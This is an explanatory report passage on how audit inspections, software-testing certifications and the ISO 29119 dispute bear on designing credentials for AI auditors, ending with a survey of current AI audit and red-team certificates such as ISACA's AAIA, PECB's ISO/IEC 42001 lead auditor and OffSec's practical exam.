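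According to a PCAOB board member's statement of December 2025, the PCAOB had more than 500 inspectors, who examined 220 to 230 firms and reviewed over 900 audits each year.

Inspectors mostly judge how an auditor worked rather than whether the client's accounts were right. In a working paper, DeFond and Lennox examined deficiencies that inspectors found in audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. None of the deficiencies in their sample indicated that the auditor had missed or failed to report an existing serious weakness. The auditors had not properly done tests that might have found one, or had misjudged how much a weakness mattered.

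### Does inspection improve audits?

The PCAOB has to inspect every firm that audits a company registered with the SEC, including foreign firms, but some governments have barred its inspectors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The first group more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls, and their clients manipulated their earnings less. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the gap, though countries that bar inspectors may also have changed in other ways over the same years.

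A going-out-of-business warning is a doubtful measure of audit quality. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia used PCAOB inspection data and found that audits with the warning were more likely to have deficiencies. Some auditors may issue the warning to protect themselves after weak work.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compares year-to-year changes at audit firms that inspectors criticised heavily with changes at other firms. This removes the effects of lasting differences between firms and of any trend that affected them all. Where inspectors had reported more deficiencies in audits of controls, auditors went on to issue more adverse opinions on their clients' controls. They did so for clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so they were not just issuing more adverse opinions indiscriminately.

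Inspections may also improve audits that inspectors cannot see. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) found that foreign auditors' first inspections also improved their work for clients not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. The PCAOB would not normally look at those clients' files, so the firms had probably changed their general methods.

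Less favorable evidence comes from *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, in which Zhang and Gunny found that a report of serious deficiencies at a smaller firm, of the kind inspected every three years, was a sign of worse audits. The firm's clients were more likely to have to correct their accounts. For large firms, which are inspected every year, the reports did not clearly separate good audits from bad.

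Auditors also respond to being inspected. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examined the checks that audit firms run on their own staff. Teams could often predict which audits their firm would inspect and worked harder on those. After a good rating they returned to their earlier level of effort, but after a bad one they worked harder on the same client's later audits. Inspections meant to show ordinary work should therefore be unannounced, and planted faults work best as a surprise for the same reason.

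Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that inspection changes what auditors do. But they can't show how many frauds it has prevented, which is what an investor would most like to know.

### A smaller PCAOB

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the provision did not survive the Senate. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July at the request of the SEC's new chairman. In December the board cut its budget by 9.4%, from $399.7 million to $362.1 million, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025), and more than halved its chair's salary. One board member supported the cuts but worried about keeping skilled people.

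The SEC then replaced most of the board. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes Logothetis, the new chair, as a retired auditor from EY, one of the largest firms that the PCAOB inspects. His experience is relevant, though an investor might prefer a chair with more distance from those firms. In November 2026 the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC agrees, spending will be about 12% below the 2025 budget. The accompanying plan would overhaul inspections to find bad audits faster and direct enforcement towards misconduct that has caused demonstrable financial damage.

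The board has also been loosening some rules. It proposed rescinding parts of a 2024 standard, including a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved an amended standard in November, and it takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

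*PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results in the latest inspections of the six largest firms. Audits may have improved, or inspectors may have become more lenient, and the results alone aren't enough to tell which. The public would have the same doubt about an AI inspectorate that published only its own pass rates.

### Checking what is easy to check

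Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument against the spread of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argues that an audit's quality is hard to observe. A clean opinion looks the same whether the auditor was careful or lucky, so auditors and the people who use their opinions rely on visible procedure instead. Examining a large organisation's work directly is slow and expensive, so auditors examine its systems for controlling the work, and the organisation learns to produce the records they want. The audit then reassures people even though the work itself goes largely unexamined. Power called such audits "rituals of verification".

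The Georgia accountant's complaint about cash fits this explanation well, and so do the teams that saved their effort for the audits they expected their firm to inspect.

Practitioners describe their work differently. In *A new frontier*, an article in the American accountants' institute's Journal of Accountancy, Richard Jackson of EY stresses that auditors can tailor an audit to the risks. He would examine an AI system that helps with heart surgery very differently from one that books holidays. The institute's accountants argued more bluntly in 1939 that examining every transaction would cost most businesses far more than it was worth. Auditors have to place some reliance on samples and controls, and this becomes a ritual only if they stop asking whether the controls work.

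The 1939 rule is evidence against an inevitable drift, since it required auditors to leave the office and inspect goods in person. But the fictitious trade had been growing for about 15 years by then, and the custom changed only after a national scandal. The inspection studies also count partly against Power's argument, because if auditing were a ritual, auditors should not have responded to criticism as DeFond and Lennox found they did. However, those auditors improved their checking of companies' controls, which is the kind of auditing that worried Power.

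### What carries over to AI outputs

The main lesson of McKesson applies directly to AI. An auditor who sees only the chatbot developer's own test results is in the same position as Price Waterhouse was with the invoices, and reading twice as many would not help much. The auditor could instead collect fresh letters from a surgery and compare them with the chatbot's summaries, which is the equivalent of visiting the warehouse, and ask the doctors what errors they have seen without going through the developer, as auditors now write to debtors. A professional body could make both steps normal practice and still let the auditor decide which letters to collect. AI auditing could also adopt inspection, with a second auditor re-marking some of the first one's letters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB's model.

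Financial auditors can also rely on agreed accounting rules, while AI auditors have no agreed rules for how an AI system should behave. Two accountants may disagree about the value of old stock, but they apply the same rules and can both count it. There is no accepted list of the facts that a medical summary must keep. Danielle Supkis Cheek, of the accounting software company Caseware, told the Journal of Accountancy that an AI assessment therefore begins with "scope negotiation", in which the vendor considers its own risks and what it is trying to guard against. The vendor may do this honestly and still leave out the fault that matters. The vendor can also influence what the auditor examines, as Coster did when he asked Price Waterhouse not to write to his customers.

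Financial and AI audits also differ in the period they need to cover. Companies close their accounts once a year, and an audit of the 2025 accounts remains an opinion about 2025. The institute wrote in 1939 that an auditor generally reports only on transactions that have already happened. A hospital that buys a chatbot wants to know how it will handle next month's letters. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. Under that rule, the hospital's assurance might end the day the developer replaced the model, even if the next annual audit were ten months away.

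## How did software testing acquire exams and standards, and why did testers divide over them?

Software testers, like AI auditors, check products that may change a week later. Over about 15 years, they acquired an international exam and a standard meant for every kind of testing. Many testers wanted neither and objected publicly, so anyone designing credentials for AI auditors can learn from the dispute.

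### From debugging to a test department

The first programmers tested their own code, mostly by running it and fixing whatever crashed. According to *Concept evolution of software testing* (Irandoust, 2016), Charles Baker distinguished testing a program from debugging it in a 1957 review of a programming textbook. Debugging removes a fault that somebody has noticed, while testing checks whether the program works.

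*The Growth of Software Testing*, a 1988 history by the testing consultants David Gelperin and Bill Hetzel, divides its subject into five periods. Until 1956, programmers only debugged. For the next two decades, people tested to show that a program did what it should. From 1979, after an influential textbook by Glenford Myers, they tested to find faults. From 1983 they used tests to evaluate quality throughout development, and from 1988 to prevent faults by planning tests before anyone wrote the code.

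The change of 1979, from showing that software works to looking for its faults, probably matters most here. Someone looking for faults in a chatbot that summarises hospital letters will pick awkward letters rather than the tidy ones they would use to show that it works. Few programmers are eager to break their own work, so the new aim was also a reason to give testing to somebody else. The dates are only approximate, though. SitePoint's *Software testing* is by someone who joined the Datapoint Corporation in 1974 and went straight into its test department, so at least one company had specialist testers five years before Myers's book.

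### Forty questions in an hour

BCS, the British institute for IT, introduced a foundation exam for testers in 1998. Four years later, the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) was founded in Edinburgh and took the idea abroad, according to *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (Gəruslu, Keleş and Değirmenci, 2026). ISTQB, a non-profit association, writes the syllabuses, glossary and exam rules. Its national boards translate the syllabuses, accredit training companies, and either run the exams or appoint someone to do so, according to *ISTQB®*, a page by GASQ, one of the exam providers.

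The foundation exam has 40 multiple-choice questions worth one point each, and the pass mark is 26, or 65%. ISTQB's *Exam Structures & Rules tables* (2026) allow 60 minutes, or 75 for people who are not native speakers of the exam's language. Certible, an exam provider, notes that there are no formal prerequisites, so candidates need no testing experience. In an older description, BCS adds that candidates may not bring books. They may take a course from an accredited company or study alone.

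ISTQB's 78-page syllabus, *Certified Tester Foundation Level (CTFL) v4.0*, has six chapters, which cover the fundamentals of testing, its place in software development, reviewing code and documents without running the program, designing tests, managing them, and tools. The chapter on design teaches methods such as equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis. If an online form should accept ages from 18 to 65, a tester using equivalence partitioning tries one age from each group that the program should treat alike, such as 10, 40 and 80. In boundary value analysis, the tester tries the ages at the edges, 17, 18, 65 and 66, because programmers often get edges wrong.

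Multiple choice suits this material because an examiner can ask which of four sets of ages covers the boundaries, but it is much less suited to finding out who would think of typing the word "eighteen" into the box. Guessing also makes the pass mark easier to reach than it looks. If every question has four options, a candidate who knows 21 answers and guesses the other 19 has about an even chance of passing.

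By May 2026 ISTQB had issued more than 1.2 million certificates in over 130 countries, from more than 1.5 million exams. Fewer people than that hold one, because ISTQB offers 23 kinds, including two about AI, and anyone with an advanced certificate must already have the foundation one. Even so, when the total passed a million, ISTQB's president spoke of "over one million certified testers" in *A global milestone in software quality* (2025). Gəruslu and colleagues cite rough estimates of 5 to 9 million testers worldwide. If every certificate belonged to a different working tester, between 13% and 24% of testers would have one, so the true share must be lower.

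Gəruslu and colleagues asked four experts, two with ISTQB certificates and two without, to rate common claims about the scheme from 1 to 5. The experts largely agreed that it gives testers a shared vocabulary (4.75 on average) and helps them find jobs (4.5). They were less convinced that it makes testing more structured and efficient (3.0). They also agreed with complaints that the exam rewards memorization (4.5) and does not properly measure testing skill (4.25), and none rated either complaint below 4. The sample is very small, but the critics included two people who held the certificates. ISTQB seems to accept some of the criticism, since it now endorses another organisation's add-on exam in practical testing.

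No published study appears to have checked whether certified testers find more faults than uncertified ones, even after more than 20 years and 1.5 million exams. The earlier research that Gəruslu and colleagues review covers other topics, such as how to teach the syllabus or how it matches international standards. Employers can therefore see from the certificate what a candidate has learned about testing, but they have no measurement of how that affects the candidate's work.

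### A standard for any form of testing

The quarrel became public over ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a standard issued jointly by two international standards organisations and the IEEE, an engineers' association. Three parts came out in 2013, covering concepts, test processes and test documents. Parts on techniques and on building tests from reusable keywords were to follow. According to IEC (2013), the aim was a set of standards that "can be used by any organization when performing any form of software testing". Testers resented the price of the documents, which Bloor's *A storm about testing* (2014) put at around £120 to download.

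One group of testers found the phrases "any organization" and "any form" hard to accept. Cem Kaner, James Bach and others had founded what they called context-driven testing, which holds that the value of a practice depends on its context and that there are therefore no best practices. A team making a pacemaker may need a written record of every test so that a regulator can follow its reasoning, but for two people making a phone game that will change within days, the same record would be out of date before anyone read it.

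In August 2014 James Christie gave a talk called "Standards – promoting quality or restricting competition?" at CAST, the conference of the Association for Software Testing, where many context-driven testers met. Another group, the International Society for Software Testing, started the "Stop 29119" petition to have the published parts of the standard withdrawn and the rest suspended.

The testers who signed the petition had different objections. Iain McCowatt thought testing varies too much to be standardized, according to a summary on Slashdot, a technology news site. Kaner was more worried about reputation. In Context-Driven Testing's *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119*, he argued that if people accepted the standard as a description of good professional practice, context-driven testing would become an example of what not to do. He called the standard "a political power play"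 and signed, although he doubted the petition would do much good.

Opponents also feared that documents would displace testing. Writing a test plan takes time away from looking for faults, and clients may settle for the visible plan, much as Power argued that people do with audits. There was some evidence that this was already happening. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) cites a 2003 report by two practitioners, Wood and James, who found that "housekeeping" documents were crowding out actual testing of medical software. Wood and James proposed adding sessions of freer testing to the standard methods, not abolishing the documents.

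Some testers also objected to who stood to make money from the standard. In TechWell's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ISO 29119* (2014), a tester who signed the petition argued that expensive and complicated standards create a market for people who sell compliance and training. The tester attributed this to incentives and accused nobody of evil intent. Michael Bolton, another context-driven tester, used the economists' term "rent-seeking", which means making money by changing the rules that others work under instead of by offering them something better. Critics suspected that some of the people writing the standard would also profit from teaching it. That is a real conflict of interest, but it is hard to avoid because committees depend on volunteers, and consultants and trainers have more reason than most to volunteer.

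### What the standard's defenders replied

Defenders had a good procedural answer. In *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections* (Banks), a member of the British panel that followed the standard's drafting wrote that opponents would have achieved more by taking their objections to their national standards bodies. Countries decide what to support through those bodies, and a petition after publication comes late. Bach suspected that the committee had agreed easily because people who disagreed were absent. Both may be right, since a freelance tester who dislikes committees is unlikely to spend years on one to stop its work.

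The testing press was also split. Professional Tester's *Book burners threaten (old) new testing standard* (2014) criticized the petition. But the magazine also complained that the working party had declined an invitation in 2010 to explain the standard to readers, and it expected the text to have been "badly mauled by too many committees and subcommittees". InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* (2014) described testers' response as largely negative, though testers who were content with the standard had little reason to write about it.

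According to the encyclopedia article *BS 7925 1*, Stuart Reid, who led the working group, answered some of the objections in September 2014, but it is unclear whether the group changed anything as a result. The standard's text partly counters the charge of rigidity. Its second part supports both scripted and unscripted testing and fits any way of organising software development, according to the abstract in iTeh Standards' *Software and systems engineering* (2013). Organisations can also claim "tailored" conformance by leaving out some requirements and explaining why.

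This defence answers the claim that the standard forbids exploration, but not Kaner's worry. Testers still have to justify leaving out a document, but not writing a useless one. The 1939 auditing rule put the same burden on accountants who did not check the stock in the warehouse, which was reasonable after the McKesson fraud. Testers had no comparable case for most of their documents, and the best testers disagreed about which ones were worth writing.

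The petition failed. IEEE (2022) lists a revised first part of the standard, published in January 2022, as active, and the working group has gone on to draft a part about testing data migration. Catalogues describe the 2013 edition as withdrawn, but only because the new one replaced it.

### Testing a text editor with and without a script

Part of the dispute can be tested by experiment. In exploratory testing, the tester designs tests while running them, using the results of each to choose the next. In test-case-based testing, the tester first writes down the inputs, steps and expected results, then follows them. Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius compared the two in a 2007 experiment. Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated it, and they describe the original in full alongside their replication.

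In 2007, 79 master's students in Helsinki tested jEdit, a real text editor in which the researchers had planted extra faults (25 in one set of features and 24 in another). Each student spent one 90-minute session testing with prepared cases and another exploring without them, on different features. They found an average of 7.04 faults exploring and 6.37 with prepared cases, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Including the roughly seven hours students had spent writing their cases, testing with cases took about 8.5 hours and exploring took 1.5, for about the same result.

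*An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) used the same editor and one of the same sets of planted faults. The 70 participants were 46 students, chosen from the better performers on a course, and 24 practitioners from three companies. Half did exploratory testing and half used test cases. Everyone had 90 minutes in total, which for the second group included writing the test cases. The exploratory group found 292 faults and the test-case group found 64 (62 in the study's breakdowns by type).

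| | Participants | Time exploring | Time with prepared cases | Faults per person, exploring | Faults per person, prepared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 experiment | 79 students | 1.5 hours | 7 hours writing, 1.5 running | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| 2013 repeat | 51 students | 4.6 hours | 14.1 hours writing, 5.4 running | 5.47 | 6.06 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 46 students, 24 practitioners | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours for both | 8.34 | 1.83 |

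One experiment found the two approaches about equal and the other found a large gap, but time accounts for most of the difference. Suppose the testers in the later experiment had divided their time as the 2007 students did, with seven hours of writing for every hour and a half of testing. They would have had about 16 minutes to run their cases. At the 2007 rate, that is enough to find slightly more than one fault, and they actually found 1.83. So the later experiment mostly shows that writing cases takes time, and gives little evidence about whether good cases, once written, find fewer faults.

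When Itkonen and Mäntylä removed the time limit for another 51 students, the students instead found slightly more faults with prepared cases than by exploring, though again the difference could be chance (p = 0.093). They reported spending 19.5 hours on prepared cases and 4.6 on exploring. They found 0.33 faults an hour with prepared cases and 1.49 by exploring.

The experiments support the context-driven testers' view that exploration takes less effort, but they do not show that it finds faults that prepared cases can't. In Afzal and colleagues' experiment, explorers found 30 of the hardest faults, which appear only with a combination of at least three inputs, while the group using prepared cases found two. But that group had only a quarter of an hour to run its tests, and people with so little time will naturally start with simple ones. The students in the two Finnish experiments had enough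 time to write cases, and the kinds of fault they found did not differ significantly between methods.

Following prepared test cases may have slightly harmed the students' judgement. In 2007 the students made twice as many false reports, such as duplicates or reports of faults that did not exist, with prepared test cases as without them. The 2013 students averaged 2.90 false reports with test cases and 1.84 without. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that people working through test cases report each mismatch with the expected result instead of asking what is causing it. These students had written the test cases themselves, so a tester using someone else's might do worse. Afzal and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in false reports.

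All three experiments used the same text editor and mostly inexperienced people. A text editor is easy to explore because most people know what it should do. Someone exploring a chemical plant's software would often not recognise a wrong answer, so a careful script by an engineer might help a great deal. Context-driven testers also had complaints. *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a critique on Bolton's DevelopSense website, finds serious problems in the 2007 study and objects to the common practice of treating exploratory testing as a technique. Both groups in these experiments learned the same techniques, including boundary values, so the experiments compared planning tests in advance with planning them during testing.

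One fair argument for scripts is that written test cases can be reused. Repeating the same tests is a good way for a company that updates its program every month to check that last month's features still work. In the 2013 figures, running the old cases took people slightly longer than exploring afresh, which suggests that reuse saves little time unless a computer can run the tests, when it saves a lot. Scripts also let a manager see what testers have covered. Companies told Itkonen in an earlier study that this was difficult with exploratory testing.

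In 2000, Jonathan Bach, James Bach's brother, described a compromise called session-based test management. The tester works for a fixed time on a written mission, keeps a log and then reviews it with the test lead. For the surgery's chatbot, the mission might be to find letters for which the chatbot's summary omits an instruction to stop a medicine. The tester could invent the letters, and the practice manager would still have a record of what the tester tried.

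Several testers also find far more faults than one. In the 2013 experiment, each student found about six faults per method, roughly a quarter of the known faults in the features tested, while the 51 students together found 46 of the 48 known faults. A review of earlier experiments, cited by Itkonen and Mäntylä, concluded that combining testers uncovers more faults than combining techniques. An organisation choosing between a second tester and a longer script should probably hire the tester.

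Experience seemed to help less than one might expect. Among the exploratory testers in Afzal and colleagues' experiment, practitioners found a median of nine faults and students six, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The practitioners averaged four years of testing experience and the students less than four months. Only 12 of the exploratory testers were practitioners, however, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. The same editor, with its planted faults, could be used to compare certified and uncertified testers.

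### A licensing exam with 81 candidates

Nobody made a serious attempt to license testers, but some American states tried to license software engineers, a wider group that includes many testers. Texas was the first, in 1998. The country's two main computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, were then working together to define what a software engineer should know. McConnell and Tripp wrote their account of what makes a profession during this effort.

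In 1999 the ACM's council came out against licensing, and in 2000 the society left the joint project because it had become too closely tied to licences. The ACM argued that licensing would be premature and would not make software more reliable. A licence is an assurance to the public that its holder can build safe software, and the ACM believed nobody yet knew enough about building safe software to give that assurance. Licensing also posed a practical problem, because American engineers normally take a general exam first, and at the time it included subjects like thermodynamics, which few programmers had studied or needed.

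Supporters could reply that doctors were licensed long before medicine could cure most diseases, and that even easy requirements keep out some incompetent people. The ACM's objection is stronger where the public can't tell easy requirements from strict ones. A hospital, for example, may stop asking how an engineer tested the software once it sees that the engineer is licensed.

Supporters of licensing got their exam in 2013, when the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the licensing exams for American states, began offering one in software engineering. Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019. Most software engineers did not need the licence, because states generally exempt people who work on their own employer's products. Candidates also usually needed an engineering degree and four years' experience. By contrast,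 the ISTQB exam takes an hour and requires no experience, and many employers look for the certificate when they hire.

American accountants, by contrast, had a market guaranteed by Congress, so a candidate who passed their exam could count on clients. Illinois requires audits of the largest AI developers, but it has not reserved the work for people with any particular qualification.

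## What credentials for AI auditors exist now, and what do they test?

Even without a legal requirement, many organisations sell certificates for AI auditors. By December 2026 there were exams for accountants, privacy specialists, management-system auditors and hackers, and the British consortium led by BCS may add another. Most are multiple-choice tests about how an organisation should govern its AI. A few, aimed at red-teamers, have candidates attack a working system. The exams barely test the skill the surgery most needs, which is comparing a summary with a letter and noticing the missing line.

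### Exams for accountants, managers and hackers

Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is the credential whose name best fits the job. It comes from ISACA, an international association of IT auditors and security specialists. Candidates have two and a half hours to answer 90 multiple-choice questions without notes or a calculator, according to ISACA's 2025 candidate guide. They must already hold an auditing or accounting qualification, so a nurse who checks AI outputs but lacks one could not apply. ISACA accepted only three qualifications at first, then added more (*Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*). The list in ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* now has 16, including accountancy qualifications from Nigeria and Hong Kong.

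ISACA has similar credentials in AI security management and AI risk. In October 2026 it was accepting applications for a trial version of a fourth, Advanced in AI Governance (ISACA, 2026). The full launch should follow in early 2027 (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*). ISC2, an association for cybersecurity professionals, expects to launch an AI security certificate at about the same time and has been looking for 3,000 volunteers to try the exam (Poireault, 2026, *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*).

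The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) certifies AI governance professionals, who typically write and run an organisation's AI policies. Its exam has 100 questions, according to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. Training Camp, which sells exam courses, says in *AIGP Certification* that 85 of the questions count towards the score and about 30% relate to case studies. Candidates need no degree or experience.

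Several companies, including the Canadian certification company PECB, offer a "lead auditor" certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook*, someone who passes the exam but has no experience can become only a "provisional auditor". A lead auditor needs five years of work experience, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of auditing.

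Organizations other than PECB also award this title. TRECCERT's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* has a pass mark of 60%, compared with PECB's 70%, and GSDC has advertised its version at half price beside a countdown clock. A hospital that sees "ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor" on a CV therefore has to ask who issued it. New York's 1896 law prevented this problem for accountants by protecting their title.

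Some smaller schemes come from people who audit algorithms. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria and trains and examines people in applying them. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, also sells courses leading to an auditor's certificate. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a practitioners' group, wants to organise the profession. ISTQB, the software testers' board, offers one certificate in testing AI systems and another in using generative AI to test software, and both require its foundation certificate.

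Red-teamers can take practical exams. OffSec, which trains ethical hackers, launched its AI Red Teamer exam in 2026. Candidates have 24 hours to break into a mock company's systems. Hack The Box's rival exam, the COAE, lasts seven days, according to the company's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026).

The table compares four of these credentials.

| | AAIA (ISACA) | AIGP (IAPP) | Lead Auditor (PECB) | OSAI+ (OffSec) |
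|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Holders of one of 16 audit or accounting qualifications | Anyone | Anyone with a secondary education | Anyone, though OffSec advises a background in cybersecurity |
| Type of test | Knowledge: 90 questions, closed book | Knowledge: 100 questions | Knowledge: 80 questions, open book | Practical: 24-hour attack, then a written report |
| Experience | No set hours beyond the entry qualification | None | Five years' work and 300 hours of auditing | None |
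| Renewal | 10 hours of AI study a year | 20 study credits every two years | Study hours and a fee over three years | Further study every three years |
| Cost | $459–599, plus $50 to apply | $649–799 | $1,000 for the exam, $500 to apply, $120 a year | From $1,749, including a course |
| Withdrawal for bad work | Possible under the code of ethics | Not mentioned on the exam page | Possible after complaints or a breach of the code | Not mentioned in the exam guide |

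All four renewal schemes rely on further study, and none requires holders to pass the same exam again. O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American database of occupations, confirms this for the AAIA. OffSec awards two titles for one pass. According to its course FAQ, the OSAI lasts for life and only the OSAI+ expires. Lifetime validity seems long in a field where Inie and colleagues saw some techniques stop working within weeks.

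### Eighty questions about how to audit

PECB's exam is a knowledge test of 80 questions, 60 of them about auditing, from the first contact with the client to follow-up visits after the report. Of the rest, 12 concern the basic ideas of AI and its management, and eight concern the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. Candidates may consult the standard during the exam, so they don't have to memorize its clauses.

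PECB publishes five sample questions, all based on a scenario in which an audit team visits Company A, which sells AI systems, for the first stage of a certification audit. The team reads the company's policies, risk documents, and then its procedures and forms, in that order. Some documents lack version numbers and approval dates. The team checks the site's security rules but does not examine all of the company's technology, and it reports its conclusions orally.

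Candidates must decide whether the team held the audit in the right place, how serious the missing details would be if nobody fixed them, and whether a spoken report was enough. They must also decide whether the team is ready to plan the next stage and whether it chose its documents in a sensible order. These are reasonable questions for someone who will lead such audits. But candidates don't learn from the story what Company A's AI systems do or whether they do it well. If Company A made the surgery's chatbot, a candidate could answer all five questions correctly without seeing a letter or a summary.

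PECB classes 44 of the 80 questions as measuring "evaluation", which here seems to mean judging how an audit team behaved. The question about missing version numbers comes closest to testing the kind of evaluation the surgery needs, because candidates have to judge how much a fault matters by classing it as a minor failure, a major failure or an opportunity for improvement. Knowing those categories would help an auditor report a missing stop instruction, but not find it.

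The pass mark is 56 correct answers. Each question has three options, so someone who knows 44 answers (55% of the total) and guesses the rest has about an even chance of passing. Candidates can also look up some of the answers, and there is no limit on retakes.

The 300 hours of auditing are more demanding. PECB checks the candidate's log and asks for two references. Valid activities include planning audits, drafting reports, visiting sites and following up on failures. However, an hour counts the same whether or not the auditor found anything, so a candidate could complete the log by auditing well-kept documents for two months.

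The AAIA has a somewhat more technical syllabus. AI operations, which include testing techniques and the supervision of AI outputs, make up 46% of the exam. Governance and risk make up 33%, and audit methods such as sampling make up 21%. The syllabus also lists 23 tasks that a holder should be able to do. Nine of these concern an organisation's management programmes, such as those for privacy and supplier checks, and only one mentions an AI system's outputs. An AAIA holder should therefore know to sample the chatbot's summaries, and perhaps how many to sample, but the exam can't show whether they would notice errors in them.

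### A day and a night inside a mock company

OffSec's candidates have to find and exploit real weaknesses. The exam network has ten computers, according to OffSec's exam guide. Six of them form two chains of three. The candidate breaks into the first computer in a chain from outside and uses it to reach the next. Both chains lead to the domain controller, the machine that manages accounts for the whole network. Once inside, the candidate can also reach a separate computer with an AI weakness. The last two computers have no planted weaknesses and are there for realism.

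Each computer with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, each with a conventional one is worth 10, and the domain controller is worth 5. The total is 100 and the pass mark is 75. For the points to add up to 100, five of the computers must have AI weaknesses, worth 75 points together. A candidate with only conventional hacking skills would score at most 25. A candidate also can't pass by completing only one of the two chains.

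Candidates then have another 24 hours to submit a report that documents every command and includes screenshots. A competent reader must be able to repeat the attack by copying and pasting from the report. OffSec may award no points for a successful attack if the documentation is inadequate. This closely resembles part of a red-teamer's job.

The exam tests the ability to search for weaknesses far better than multiple choice could, because candidates don't know which attack will work on which machine and have to change their approach when one fails. But OffSec planted the weaknesses, and points depend on submitting the correct answer for each target, so finding a fault that nobody knew about would probably earn nothing. The two computers without weaknesses could have tested for false alarms, as the fault-free summaries did in the planted-fault test, but they carry no points, so a candidate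 who wastes three hours on one loses only time.

Candidates don't need much judgement to know when an attack has succeeded, either, because they get the answer they were looking for. They are less likely to practise deciding how much a weakness matters. The contents list in OffSec's report template lists the network machine by machine and has no heading for severity. In the surgery, by contrast, a red-teamer might find 30 ways to make the chatbot leave out a line and have to tell the developers which three could kill someone.

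OffSec also encourages candidates to use AI at every stage and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely hard. This is realistic, since working red-teamers use AI too. But as models get better at hacking, candidates will need less skill of their own to earn the same 75 points, unless OffSec keeps making the exam harder. Employers may therefore want to know when a candidate passed.

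### Why judging outputs is hard to examine

Together, the two exams test knowledge of auditing rules and skill at searching for known kinds of weakness. Neither tests whether a candidate can judge an ordinary output, although a short test using outputs with planted faults would be easy to write.

A test of how well someone audits AI outputs has to use outputs about a particular subject. A nurse would do well on a test about blood thinners, while an excellent auditor of mortgage chatbots might fail it. ISACA and PECB sell their certificates across industries and in more than 150 countries, so they have good reason to test procedure, which all auditors share. A hospital could add its own test of medical summaries for candidates who already hold a general certificate. Without that test, it would be relying on the certificate as evidence of a skill the exam did not cover.

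Testing whether candidates can find novel failures is even harder. Examiners could give candidates a recently released model and have experts mark whatever the candidates find. That would be expensive, and candidates who took the exam a month apart might face different models. Multiple-choice exams are more uniform, and a candidate who fails can see that the marking was fair.

### Who vouches for the auditor?

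When a company seeks certification of its AI management system, the auditor usually works for a certification body, and the company relies on that body's judgement of its staff. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets the requirements for bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard that covers the certification of management systems in general.

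Under these standards, the certification body must decide what knowledge and skills each role requires, check that its people have them and keep records. ISO/IEC 17021-1 suggests several ways to check, including reviews of a person's record, interviews, exams and observation at work. A PECB or ISACA certificate can be part of the evidence, but the standards do not require any particular certificate.

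An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, then checks the certification body and may send assessors to watch an audit. Watching someone work should reveal more than a multiple-choice exam. But an observer who doesn't know where the faults are can see only whether the auditor follows a sensible procedure, and may well miss a faulty summary that the auditor passes.

The standards require the audit team as a whole to have the necessary competence, and the team can bring in a technical expert to advise the auditors. A certification body could therefore use the nurse's knowledge of medicines even though she holds no auditing certificate. The auditors would still decide what to report.

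UKAS checks the certification body, which checks the developer's management system, which is supposed to ensure that somebody checks the chatbot's summaries. Each check can be done well and the stop instruction can still be missing from a summary, because ISO/IEC 42006 governs audits of how a company manages AI and does not set a pass mark for the outputs.

In October 2026, the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a scheme that certifies AI systems rather than the people who audit them. The underwriting company arranges insurance for AI agents. Insurers have a stronger reason than exam companies to care whether a certificate is accurate, because they pay when an insured system causes harm.

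People can also easily mistake an AI system's certificate for evidence about the people who tested it. A hospital manager who sees that a chatbot is certified still needs to know who tested it and whether they understood medical letters.

### Losing a certificate

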